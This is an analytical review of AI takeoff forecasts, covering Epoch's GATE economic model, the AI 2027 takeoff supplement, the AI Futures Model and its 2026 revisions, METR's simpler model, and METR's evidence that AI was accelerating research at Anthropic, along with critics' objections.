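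Growth in GATE levels off after full automation partly because Epoch's model lets AI improve chips and algorithms but invent nothing else, so the general level of technology never rises. Erdil and colleagues omitted other inventions because, in many versions of the model, they would make growth accelerate towards infinity, which the solver could not handle. They say that adding them would test whether the plateau is real. An optional setting instead reduces growth by giving land or natural resources a share in production. At its highest value, doubling computing power and capital multiplies output by only 1.6, and growth slows as resources become scarce.

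### Slower automation, stronger bottlenecks and dearer chips

When Benzell and Fradkin reduced the width of the automation range from 55% to 40%, the surge in growth moved from 2027 to 2028. Raising the training requirement to its maximum, 10^41 operations, delayed full automation until the second half of the century. Growth still reached 10% in 2030 in the most pessimistic run they could set up. They objected that a model for exploring scenarios should allow one in which AI doesn't take off, and that nobody knows the right width for the automation range.

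Bottlenecks between tasks play a larger role in GATE's equations than in Epoch's summaries of the results. The table shows the largest factor by which unlimited AI labour could multiply the economy's total labour, compared with no automation. If capital keeps pace, output rises by the same factor.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Default | Workers can't switch tasks | Strongest bottlenecks (ρ = −5) | Both |
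|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 5.8 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 70% | 21 | 6.4 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 345 | 35 | 16 | 1.6 |

In the last column, AI could do 90% of all tasks and raise output by only 60%. Growth would become very fast only when the final few percent of tasks were automated. Potlogea and Ho write that even much stronger bottlenecks typically don't prevent a large acceleration in the first five years. This is plausible for most of the range, but it can't hold when the strongest bottlenecks are combined with workers who can't switch tasks, unless AI gets very close to full automation within those five years.

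None of these limits applies at 100% automation, because no task still needs human labour. If AI could never do more than 80% of tasks, the default limit would be about 60 times the original labour, and growth would eventually slow. Sustained rapid growth in GATE therefore depends on the assumption that AI will be able to do every task.

Epoch built three optional additions to GATE to slow the growth it projects. One reduces the benefit the planner expects from research, one makes the planner unsure whether AI can ever do more than 30% of tasks, and one prevents workers from switching tasks. Potlogea and Ho found that with all three, the modeled economy grew 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks. That is about the peak rate of the fastest-growing East Asian economies in the twentieth century. Growth still exceeded 30% a year around full automation.

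The first addition barely changed investment in 2025. This may be because λ is so low that counting each research dollar as ten cents reduces the resulting growth in efficiency by only 28%. Adding uncertainty lowered investment from 24% to 15% of world output, which is still many times more than companies spent.

Higher costs for expanding computing power would slow growth in GATE, because the planner would get fewer chips for the same money. Doubling the stock of computing power in a year costs ten times the normal price by default, and 24 times if the exponent is 5 instead of 4. These costs delay automation and then limit how fast the economy can add digital workers. AI could still replace every human worker, so the shortage of human labour would not return.

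### Criticism from economists and AI researchers

Benzell and Fradkin's main economic objection is to the planner. Countries and companies compete, so they may duplicate one another's training runs, and governments can change how much a society saves. Benzell would let users set the savings rate. He also points out that automation would move income from workers to owners of capital, who may save a different share of it. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that a planner leaves out competition and market power, and suggest modelling markets in future work.

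The two economists also think GATE makes physical work too easy to automate. Automating every job would mean building robots and replacing much of the world's existing equipment, but GATE treats all ordinary capital as the same. Epoch concedes this in its announcement. Potlogea and Ho reply more generally that no model can include every bottleneck, and that adding more and more of them risks forcing the result people want. That warning is fair, but the full automation GATE assumes requires robots, so leaving them out makes its dates too early.

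Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed GATE for Epoch, thought its takeoff was too slow. Even its 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than the takeoff he considers most likely. He called some of its assumptions "fatal" because they effectively leave out AI that is faster or better than people, and such AI might speed up research or find new ways to make chips. He also noted that the model has no separate category for experiment compute. Greenblatt spent only about three hours on the review and was unsure how some parts of the model worked, but the equations support his main objection, because research in them depends on how much money the planner spends, and smarter AI contributes only by making the economy richer.

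Potlogea and Ho accept that GATE can't produce a software intelligence explosion as people usually imagine it. Software could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew by about 1,000% a year. This is because, at the default λ, improving software a hundredfold in one year would require progress about 6.6 times as fast as in 2025, which would take about 700,000 times as much research spending. That is $3.5 quadrillion, more than thirty times the world's output in 2025, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

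## The AI 2027 forecast: human research time divided by a speed-up

GATE leaves out AI systems that directly speed up their own improvement by doing AI research. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, models only that loop. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland is a professional forecaster. Their median estimate is that superintelligence arrives about one year after AI can do all of an AI company's coding. They hold the supply of chips fixed, so all the progress in that year comes from better software.

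AI 2027 divides the year into three steps. For each step, it estimates how long human researchers would need without AI's help, then divides that time by the progress multiplier, the factor by which AI speeds up research.

### The milestones

A superhuman coder (SC) is an AI that does the coding in AI research, while people still choose the experiments. It codes as well as the company's best coder and finishes tasks 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies for every human researcher it has, using 5% of its computing power.

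A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is just as fast and numerous, but can do the whole job of the best human AI researcher, including choosing experiments and interpreting the results.

A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) exceeds an SAR by twice the gap between the company's median researcher and its best. The gap is a ratio, so doubling it means squaring the ratio. If the best researcher is three times as good as the median, an SIAR is nine times as good as the best.

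Artificial superintelligence (ASI) extends this standard to every cognitive task. On each one, it exceeds the best human professional by twice the gap between that professional and the profession's median.

### Turning decades into months

The human-only times assume that researchers have just built the AI in question but cannot use it in their work, and that the number of researchers and chips does not increase. The ranges in the table cover 80% of the probability, except for the first calendar range, which runs from zero to the 90th percentile.

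| Step | Human-only time, years | Multiplier, start to end | Calendar time, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 15% chance of 0, otherwise 4 (1.5 to 10) | 5 to 25 | 0.3 (0 to 0.95) |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.3 (0.04 to 56) |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 (0.01 to over 100) |

Take the step from SAR to SIAR. If the multiplier stayed at 25, 19 years of human research would take 19/25 = 0.76 years, or about nine months. But the AI improves along the way, and by the end the multiplier is 250. Suppose it rises by the same percentage with each equal share of the work, so that it equals 25 · 10^x once a share x is complete. Adding up the time for all the shares gives

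(19/25) · (1 − 1/10) / ln 10 = 0.30 years

The calculation gives a total of 3.6 months, the same as the published median. The first half of the work takes 2.7 months and the second half takes less than four weeks. The same calculation reduces the 95 years between SIAR and ASI to under two months.

The human-only time can be divided by the multiplier because the multiplier compares researchers with and without AI at the same stage, facing the same remaining problems, as Lifland points out in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview. As ideas get harder to find, the human-only time grows, so the multiplier doesn't need a separate correction.

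Calculating by hand from the medians gives about ten months for the three steps. The simulation's median for the whole takeoff is 13 months, because adding the medians of lopsided distributions doesn't give the median of the total. The simulation's 80% range runs from three months to more than seventy years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch about the earlier steps. Four of them gave a combined median of 0.55 years from SC to SAR, and three gave a median of one year from SAR to SIAR, assuming that an SAR arrives in 2027. Both medians are longer than the model's. The forecasters' 90th percentile was 2.1 years for each step, compared with the model's 0.95 years from SC to SAR and 56 years from SAR to SIAR.

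### Where the multipliers come from

A superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast, but people would still have to choose experiments and wait for the results. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore guess how much a company could speed up its research with almost unlimited coding labour. It could use all its chips on one project at a time (a gain of 1.5 to 3 times), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), waste less computing power on bugs (1.2 to 2) and test more variables at once (1.1 to 1.5). Multiplying these gains, with a small reduction because copies of the same AI share blind spots, gives 5.8, and they settle on a speed-up of 5.

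For an SAR, the same method gives 417, which they reject because it "feels too high". They use two other estimates instead.

One estimate starts with researchers who work 30 times as fast on the same chips, and so have a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of thinking. The median answer in an informal poll of six AI safety researchers was that a tenth of the computing power would cut their speed to 60%. Kokotajlo and Lifland lower this to 40% for researchers at leading companies, whose work needs more computing, and extrapolate to 22% for a thirtieth. Their formula gives 26%, but the difference is small here. Thirty times 22% is about 7. They multiply this by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers, by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best, and by roughly a half for the loss of diversity, which gives a speed-up of 26.

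The other estimate uses a survey of five current and former employees of leading AI companies, who were asked how much faster AI would progress with 30 copies of every colleague working 30 times as fast. Their answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 and averaged about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland double this average, because only about half of AI progress comes from software, and multiply by the same 2.5 for skill to get 24.

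The two results are less independent than they seem, because both use the factor of 2.5. It comes from asking eight friends of the forecasters who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Their median answer was that a company staffed entirely by its best researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as one staffed by its median researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland take the square root of 6.25 to get 2.5, since a real company already has a mixture of researchers.

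The later multipliers depend on estimates from the same eight people, whose median for the gap was 3.25 when they considered only research taste. An SIAR is two such gaps above an SAR, and 3.25 squared is about 10, so the multiplier rises from 25 to 250. For ASI, Kokotajlo and Lifland multiply by another 8, assuming that taste can improve far beyond the human range. They assume this mainly because differences between researchers show no sign of shrinking towards the top.

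### Where the human-only times come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the four years from SC to SAR by considering what the coder might still lack. They give a 15% chance that it is already an SAR. If it needs only new training exercises, they guess two years. If those exercises need far more computing power, or if the missing skills require a scientific advance, they guess about five.

From SAR to SIAR, the AI 2027 forecast applies a rule of diminishing returns, under which each doubling of all the research done so far improves AI's research skill by the same factor. It assumes that matching the company's median researcher takes ten years of research at the 2025 pace and that reaching an SAR takes five more, which multiplies the total by 1.5. The gap from SAR to SIAR is twice as large as the gap from median researcher to SAR, so the total must be multiplied by 1.5 twice more, to almost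 34 years. That leaves about 19 years of research at the 2025 pace.

This rule magnifies any error in the five-year figure. If the true figure were one year, the answer would be 2.3 years instead of 19, and if it were 25 years, the answer would be nearly 400.

Lifland measures the 95 years from SIAR to ASI in units of the gap between SAR and SIAR. He allows a bit less than one unit for surpassing the best researcher in the whole field instead of one company, and half a unit for extending the AI's skill to all other cognitive tasks. As he explains in the comments on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, these add up to 1.25, which he raises to 1.5 because he expects returns to fall. His range is 0.3 to 7.5 units. Combined with the uncertainty in the previous step, this range produces the upper figure of a million years, which Kokotajlo and Lifland consider probably too high.

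### Acceleration with a fixed supply of chips

These guesses also imply a value for the returns to research, r, which here means doublings of the progress multiplier per doubling of cumulative research. Going from 10 to 15 years of research is 0.58 doublings. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the multiplier rises fivefold over that span, which is 2.3 doublings, so r is about 4.

The AI 2027 forecast puts Davidson's comparable estimate at 2 in 2022 and 1.2 later. Davidson relied mainly on how much less computing power new algorithms need to match old results. The forecast gives more weight to abilities that old algorithms might never reach with any amount of computing power. It compares them to Magnus Carlsen, who could study chess for billions of years without matching the best chess programs. This is a good reason to think that efficiency data understate r, but it doesn't show by how much.

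AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives lower values of r for the forecast, 2.77 in one part of the calculation and 1.56 in another. The doubling ratio b is then 0.64 or 0.78 by the formula given earlier, so each doubling of the multiplier takes roughly 0.7 times as long as the one before. The published medians imply a slightly slower acceleration. A doubling takes an average of 2.1 months between SC and SAR, 1.1 months between SAR and SIAR, and 0.6 months between SIAR and ASI, so each doubling takes about 0.8 times as long as the one before.

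Kokotajlo and Lifland concentrate on software because a company can use a better algorithm almost at once, while better chips take a long time to manufacture in quantity. Leaving out new chips makes little difference to a takeoff of ten months but matters a great deal in a slow one, because AI could keep improving with more chips after software research had stalled. Holding chips fixed therefore makes the results more extreme, with many very fast takeoffs and a substantial number that last for decades. The model that replaced this one lets computing power grow and has a slower median takeoff.

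### Objections to the later steps

Lifland told AXRP that the human-only times are the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask about them. Nobody has watched a fixed group of researchers work on a fixed set of chips for 19 years, let alone 95. Kokotajlo and Lifland also raise the problem that AI may eventually make discoveries that people never could. The human-only time and the multiplier would then both be infinite, and dividing one by the other would give no answer.

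In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), the software engineer Steve Newman objected that the forecast is a chain of guesses, each depending on the one before, so the result deserves less confidence than any single guess. He also could not follow the argument for the 95 years at all. Lifland replied that the forecasts, "while very flawed", still seemed better to him than any evidence or intuition he had used before. His reply explains why he relies on the forecasts but does not rebut Newman's point about confidence.

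Newman's main objection was based on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that limits how much a process can gain when only part of it speeds up. If 1% of the work can't go any faster, the whole can't go more than 100 times as fast. For a multiplier of 2,000, at most 0.05% of the work can stay at its original speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland had answered a simpler version of the objection by pointing out that better-chosen experiments multiply progress even if the experiments take just as long to run. Newman thought AI research involved too many different activities for that to be enough.

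Greenblatt, the researcher who reviewed GATE, gave a stronger answer in the comments. By definition, an SAR is at least as good as people at any task that would otherwise hold up the research, and 30 times as fast. A task that is hard to automate therefore delays the SAR's arrival but doesn't limit the multiplier afterwards. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* (2025), Newman withdrew the objection. He added that he might now expect the milestones to take longer to reach, since they require much broader skills than he had assumed.

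How much an AI could learn from a fixed amount of experiment compute remains in dispute. Greenblatt guesses that the best employees use compute ten times as well as the median employee. By extrapolation, an SIAR would use it a hundred times as well as the best employees, which he finds plausible. But he thinks the forecast's multipliers are too high and its human-only times somewhat too long. On balance, he expects a somewhat slower takeoff than forecast, with a substantial chance of a much slower one.

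*When Decades Become Days*, a later essay by Newman in Second Thoughts, describes what a 2,500-fold speed-up might require. AI would have to choose experiments ten times as well, learn five times as much from each, avoid the bugs that ruin half of them, and run them on a twenty-fifth of the computing power. Newman thinks any one of these would be remarkable.

The forecast is very sensitive to this question. If the multiplier stayed at 25 once an SAR existed, the remaining 114 years of human research would take four and a half years instead of five and a half months. The short takeoff therefore depends on multipliers well above 25. The evidence for these is eight people's opinions about human researchers, extrapolated far beyond the human range.

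The last step also assumes that skill at AI research carries over to everything else. One commenter on Newman's post said this assumption was under-argued given its importance. Lifland replied that work on long and varied research projects teaches skills that apply elsewhere, and that an AI with superhuman ability to learn from little data could quickly pick up the rest. He conceded that he and Kokotajlo had not justified this thoroughly in the supplement because they "didn't get around to it".

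Newman's essay raises the related difficulty that some skills may need practice in the real world. Waymo discovered only after renting a parking lot in San Francisco that its driverless cars would honk at one another there at night. An AI with two months to become superhuman at running a business would have little opportunity to practice.

Training also takes time. In the scenario, the company avoids some of this delay by generally improving the AIs it has instead of training new ones from scratch. But AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledges that the group had only recently begun to account for the time needed to retrain AI with new algorithms. Doing so made very fast takeoffs less likely in its newer model. Omitting retraining time matters most between SIAR and ASI, where the forecast fits 95 years of research into less than two months.

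The blogger titotal's well-known critique, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, covers only the separate forecast of when superhuman coders will arrive, so its objections don't directly apply to the takeoff forecast.

### The storyline and the forecast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a single story with two endings. In the ending where the leading company keeps racing, superintelligence arrives in December 2027. The forecast gives a distribution of dates and starts from the same point as the story, a superhuman coder in March 2027.

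| Milestone | Scenario, racing ending | Forecast median | Forecast 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAR | August 2027 | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 |
| SIAR | November 2027 | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 |
| ASI | December 2027 | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 |

Lifland told AXRP that the takeoff forecast influenced the spacing of the milestones in the story, but otherwise mainly explained the group's reasoning. Changing the story's dates would have required a lot of rewriting, so the group mostly kept them while its estimates continued to change. The racing ending's nine months from SC to ASI are therefore a little shorter than the forecast's median and do not reflect its long tail.

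The forecast also assumes, rather than estimates, that a takeoff would begin in March 2027. When the scenario came out, the group considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but its members' median estimates were later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030.

In 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that AI had been progressing at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. That comparison covers the period leading up to automated coding, which the scenario forecasts from trends in computing power and benchmark scores. It doesn't test the estimates that determine how long the takeoff lasts, which are how long humans alone would take to do the research and how much AI speeds it up.

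## The AI Futures Model: coding, research taste and compute growth

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the AI 2027 forecast with a single simulation that covers both the arrival of automated coding and the takeoff after it. With Lifland's inputs, superintelligence follows automated coding within a year in 26% of runs and within three years in 43%. The median takeoff therefore lasts more than three years, compared with 13 months in the AI 2027 forecast, although the new takeoff period starts at a slightly easier milestone. Most of the slowdown comes from a new estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves.

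### The milestones

An Automated Coder (AC) can replace an AI company's entire coding staff. If the company dismissed its human coders and gave 5% of its computing power to ACs, its work would go as fast as with human coders and no AI. The superhuman coder in AI 2027 also had to be far faster and more numerous than the staff it replaced.

A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) can also choose and interpret experiments as well as the company's best researcher, so the company no longer needs any human researchers. Unlike AI 2027's definition, this one doesn't require a SAR to be 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous, so the milestone is easier to reach.

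Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the leading human experts in almost every kind of cognitive work. AI Futures Project's test is whether it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. For artificial superintelligence (ASI), the group applies the AI 2027 standard to the same jobs: the AI must exceed the best human by twice the gap between the best human and the median.

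The group measures these gaps in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's abilities vary. If a company's best researcher is three standard deviations above its median researcher, a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is nine above the median. About one person in 10^19 would be that good. The group describes its conversion of research skill into general ability as very rough, so the dates for TED-AI and ASI are less reliable than those for AC and SAR.

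### How coding, taste and chips combine

Effective compute determines how good AI is at coding and at research taste. The simulation then calculates research effort as

research effort = experiments run × research taste

Coding labour and experiment compute together determine how many experiments the company can run. Neither can fully replace the other, so adding coders without adding chips helps less and less. With the model's median setting for this limit and an illustrative weight of one quarter on coding, unlimited coding labour would let the company run at most about seven times as many experiments on the same chips. Research taste has no such limit in the short run, because it raises the value of every experiment.

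Research effort improves software through the law of motion given earlier. Better software and more training compute raise effective compute, which further improves coding and research taste.

The first stage of a run ends when an AC arrives. The December version estimated that date using the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of coding task that an AI can complete with a given reliability, where length means how long the task takes a skilled human. Forecasters extrapolated the time horizon to the length they thought an AC would need.

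The second stage runs from AC to SAR. It is short if automated coding speeds up research a lot, if AI already has good research taste when the AC arrives, or if that taste improves fast. In the third stage, AI does all the research, and further gains in coding matter little because the company has too few chips to test everything it could write. In some runs of the model, ASI follows SAR within months, while in others progress stops accelerating and ASI arrives only after computing power grows.

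### When better taste is enough

The fastest runs usually involve what the AI Futures Project calls a taste-only singularity, in which better research taste is enough to make each doubling of the progress multiplier take less time than the last, without more chips or better coding.

Suppose each doubling of software multiplies research taste by 2^m, and ideas getting harder to find divides the pace by 2^β. With everything else fixed,

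growth rate of S = k · S^(m−β)

Progress accelerates if m is larger than β. The multiplier rises in step with taste, so its doubling ratio is

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

With Lifland's median inputs, β is 0.315 and m is 0.248, so b is about 1.2 and research taste alone does not accelerate progress. If m were only about 27% higher, progress would hold steady. The doublings get shorter in 38% of runs, and in 17% of runs b is below 0.7, which is at least as aggressive as the AI 2027 forecast.

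The value of m depends on two estimates. One is how much more the best researcher at a company learns from each experiment than the median researcher, which Lifland put at 3.7 times. The other is how quickly AI moves through the human range of taste, which the group estimated from its speed through the human range on other measures. The AI 2027 forecast had instead inferred this speed from a guess about the years between SC and SAR. Using historical data is an improvement, but AI may not improve at choosing experiments in the same way it improved at the skills in those data.

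There are no data on research taste beyond the human range, and the simulation assumes that taste keeps improving by the same factor with each standard deviation. If the best researcher is three standard deviations above the median and 3.7 times as good, an SIAR is about 14 times as good as the best researcher, though nobody knows whether experiments can be chosen that well.

### The December 2025 results

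Lifland did not simply adopt the output of his own model. He raised the chance of a fast takeoff slightly and the chance of a moderately fast one a good deal:

| Time from AC to ASI | Model with Lifland's inputs | Lifland's adjusted view |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Under 3 years | 43% | 60% |

Lifland's main reason was that the simulation leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip manufacturing and the wider economy. These take longer to speed up than software does, but he thought a year might be enough for a substantial effect. This matters mostly in runs where taste alone doesn't produce acceleration, because extra chips could still bring ASI within three years. He also thought companies with abundant AI labour would move towards research that needs fewer experiments. He thought mistakes in the model would probably make the real takeoff slower, but he gave this less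 weight.

The adjustment lowers Lifland's median from more than three years to less than three, so his conclusion about the typical takeoff depends on a part of the economy that he judged by intuition.

Kokotajlo made a similar adjustment to the results from his own inputs. He said he trusted the model less on takeoff than on arrival dates, and that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than the values of particular parameters.

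When takeoff is measured from SC instead of AC, 38% of runs with Lifland's inputs reach ASI as fast as the AI 2027 median. The new model also produces fewer very fast or very slow takeoffs, because its supply of chips grows. The group still thought the model's probability of a takeoff shorter than ten years was too low, because AI doesn't speed up the supply of chips in the model.

Early arrival and fast takeoff tend to go together in the simulation. Among runs that reach SC in 2027, 35% have a b lower than AI 2027's, about twice the share among all runs. The group built in part of this link by assuming that an AI which improves quickly at coding probably also improves quickly at research taste. Kokotajlo was not sure the link was real, arguing that if AGI came late, a huge stock of chips would have built up by then and takeoff might be extremely fast.

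### METR's eight-parameter model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa thought that made it hard to understand and too sensitive to its assumptions, so in February 2026 he published a model with eight in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. He singled out one of the 33, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Changing it could move the arrival of an AC from 2028 to 2049, and Kwa doubted that anyone could estimate it precisely, because the time horizon itself is too poorly defined.

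Kwa's law of motion is

growth rate of S = (L / (1−f))^α · C^ζ · S^(−β)

L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The share follows an S-shaped curve that approaches but never reaches 100%. In the AI Futures Model, the matching curve for coding levels off at 105%, so AI passes full automation at a finite level of ability. Kwa called the 105% figure "somewhat arbitrary".

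At 99% automation, each remaining task gets a hundred times as much human labour. But Kwa's ranges put α between about 0.1 and 0.35, so this makes research only 1.6 to 5 times as fast. Going from 50% to 99% automation also takes a long time, because with his inputs it requires three to eight orders of magnitude more effective compute. That is similar to the range Davidson considered for going from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks.

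The median run reaches 99% automation in 2032. By 2035, software in most runs is 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient as in 2026, and research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high. Much of the increase comes from chips, whose supply Kwa assumes will grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards.

Kwa presents these as forecasts of when AI will automate research, and does not estimate the time from SAR to ASI. His model does not include research taste as a separate factor, so growth in the model can't keep accelerating unless the supply of people or chips does. He acknowledges that takeoff could be faster than his model predicts if superhuman taste made research orders of magnitude more efficient. The comparison shows how much the AI Futures Model's shortest takeoffs depend on taste, since without it AI still becomes enormously more efficient, but over years.

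### Changes in April and August 2026

The group's forecasts for when an AC will arrive changed a lot during 2026. These are each forecaster's median dates, after personal adjustments. Brendan Halstead, a co-author of the updates, published his first forecast in August.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
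| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mostly to faster progress in coding. The forecasters' medians for an AC and for TED-AI both moved about a year and a half earlier, so the expected time between the two milestones hardly changed.

In August the group, which had relied on time horizons alone, added two other ways to estimate when an AC will arrive. One uses AI companies' revenue, and the other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kwa had recommended uplift as a more direct measure. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, estimated that the gain above 1 was doubling every five months, and guessed that an AC would correspond to an uplift of 20. The gain then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. With this simple version of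 the method, AI Futures Project gets a date of May 2028. The three methods gave similar dates.

Two other August changes affected the length of takeoff, in opposite directions. One, the allowance for retraining mentioned earlier, makes the typical takeoff somewhat slower because the simulated company now has to train a model before it benefits from a new algorithm.

Lifland raised his estimates of research taste after seeing results from a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. He raised his estimate of how fast AI improves through the human range by about a tenth, and his estimate of the best researcher's advantage over the median from 3.7 to 4 times. If his other inputs have not changed since December, the formula now gives a b of about 1.07, down from 1.2. Kokotajlo and Halstead assumed faster improvement than Lifland, and their figures would give a b of about 0.9 with his value of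 β.

These seemingly small differences have a large effect on the duration. If the first doubling of the multiplier takes a month, ten doublings take 26 months at b = 1.2, about 14 months at 1.07 and six and a half months at 0.9. Forecasters whose estimates of how quickly AI acquires taste differ by less than 50% can therefore disagree fourfold about the duration. These figures exclude growth in chips and time spent on training.

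The forecasters still adjusted the output by hand. Kokotajlo and Lifland both made takeoff faster. Halstead gave each run an upper limit on the time from AC to TED-AI, with equal chances of two years, five years, ten years or no limit, to allow for AI speeding up chip production. He also gave each run a 25% chance of a six-month minimum, in case research includes slow steps that the simulation omits. According to AI Futures Project, all these forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government intervention or other deliberate slowdown.

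### Evidence from inside Anthropic

Less than three months later, METR published evidence that none of the forecasters had expected, from an 11-week study of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR's staff examined internal test results, records of training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

One estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7).

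The 1.7-fold figure covers all progress, including progress from larger training runs. If half of progress comes from software, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed in AI 2027, software research would have to go about 2.4 times as fast to produce a 1.7-fold acceleration overall. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this overall acceleration is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, the chance of that much acceleration by November 2026 had been less than 4%.

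The measurement is uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports an overall acceleration of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and 1.4 times if one includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also can't fully check the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers found most informative.

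Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR credited AI with too much of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but not faster growth in experiment compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. A model by Greenblatt suggests that doubling the usual growth rate of experiment compute would alone make progress 1.24 times as fast. That would still leave a 1.6-fold acceleration to explain, so this objection by itself does little to weaken METR's conclusion.

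Tadepalli has more serious doubts about how much AI helps each researcher. In informal polls, Anthropic employees reported working up to 12 times as fast. He calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff to keep the newest AI rather than return to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts that answer into a speed-up of 1.3 times for each researcher and only about 1.1 times for overall progress.

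The OpenAI answers compare one AI with an older one, so they understate the benefit over having no AI, and Tadepalli expects the true figure to be higher. Still, combining his estimates for labour and experiment compute gives an acceleration of nearly 1.4 times. That fits the low end of METR's range and implies that much less than 80% of the credit belongs to AI.

### The November 2026 revision

Lifland and colleagues revised their forecast by keeping the model's equations and parameter distributions and discarding the runs that did not match a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026. In the remaining runs, the median date for a SAR is February 2027. Adding a second condition, a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, makes the date later, because the runs that met the first condition had typically been speeding up even more steeply.

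They compared this with several simpler extrapolations. All the results below are dates on which a SAR arrives, not takeoff lengths.

| Method | Arrival of SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered for 1.7 times | February 2027 |
| Recent improvement in research taste, continued in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in AI's speed-up of research per point of benchmark progress | July or December 2027 |
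| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up reported by employees | Mid-2028 |

The group also cites a toy model of Davidson's that gives about a year to superintelligence, if a software intelligence explosion happens.

The filtered model gives the earliest date partly because it lets automation speed up progress further, and partly because AI develops research taste early in the surviving runs. In the median surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. Halstead had reported some independent support for this in August: in P-Zero's preliminary results, the model Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste on tasks with checkable answers.

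Filtering is weak when so few runs pass, because it finds the combinations of inputs that best reproduce the surprise within the existing equations, even if the equations themselves caused the miss. Lifland and colleagues considered both wrong parameter values and wrong modelling choices. They called their analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion, but the first of their leading candidate explanations concerns coding by AI close to the AC milestone.

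The duration of takeoff depends on which explanation is right. If AI is closer to automating all coding than the forecasters thought, takeoff starts sooner but isn't necessarily shorter. If its research taste is better than they thought, the second stage requires less improvement. If its taste is improving faster, the third stage speeds up as well. Filtering for early acceleration probably favours the last explanation, since the simulation links fast progress in coding to fast progress in taste. Kokotajlo had already questioned whether early arrival and fast takeoff go together.

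After weighing the results, the update's authors all expected a SAR in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, and their estimates of the chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. Those estimates depend on both when a SAR arrives and how long the step from SAR to TED-AI takes. If a SAR comes first, even the lowest estimate implies that at least a third of the takeoffs starting in 2027 reach TED-AI before the end of that year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he too expects much more capable AI to follow a SAR quickly.

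METR's evidence is more informative about when a takeoff will start than about how long it will last. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, calls it strong evidence that AI will automate research soon, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until superintelligence. More capable AI supplied much more research labour than he had expected. It is less clear whether extra labour will keep speeding up progress, because a shortage of experiment compute might only start to limit progress at several times today's pace, and a twofold acceleration is too small to test this. Davidson thinks it "could still go either way" and is less confident of an explosion than Lifland and colleagues.

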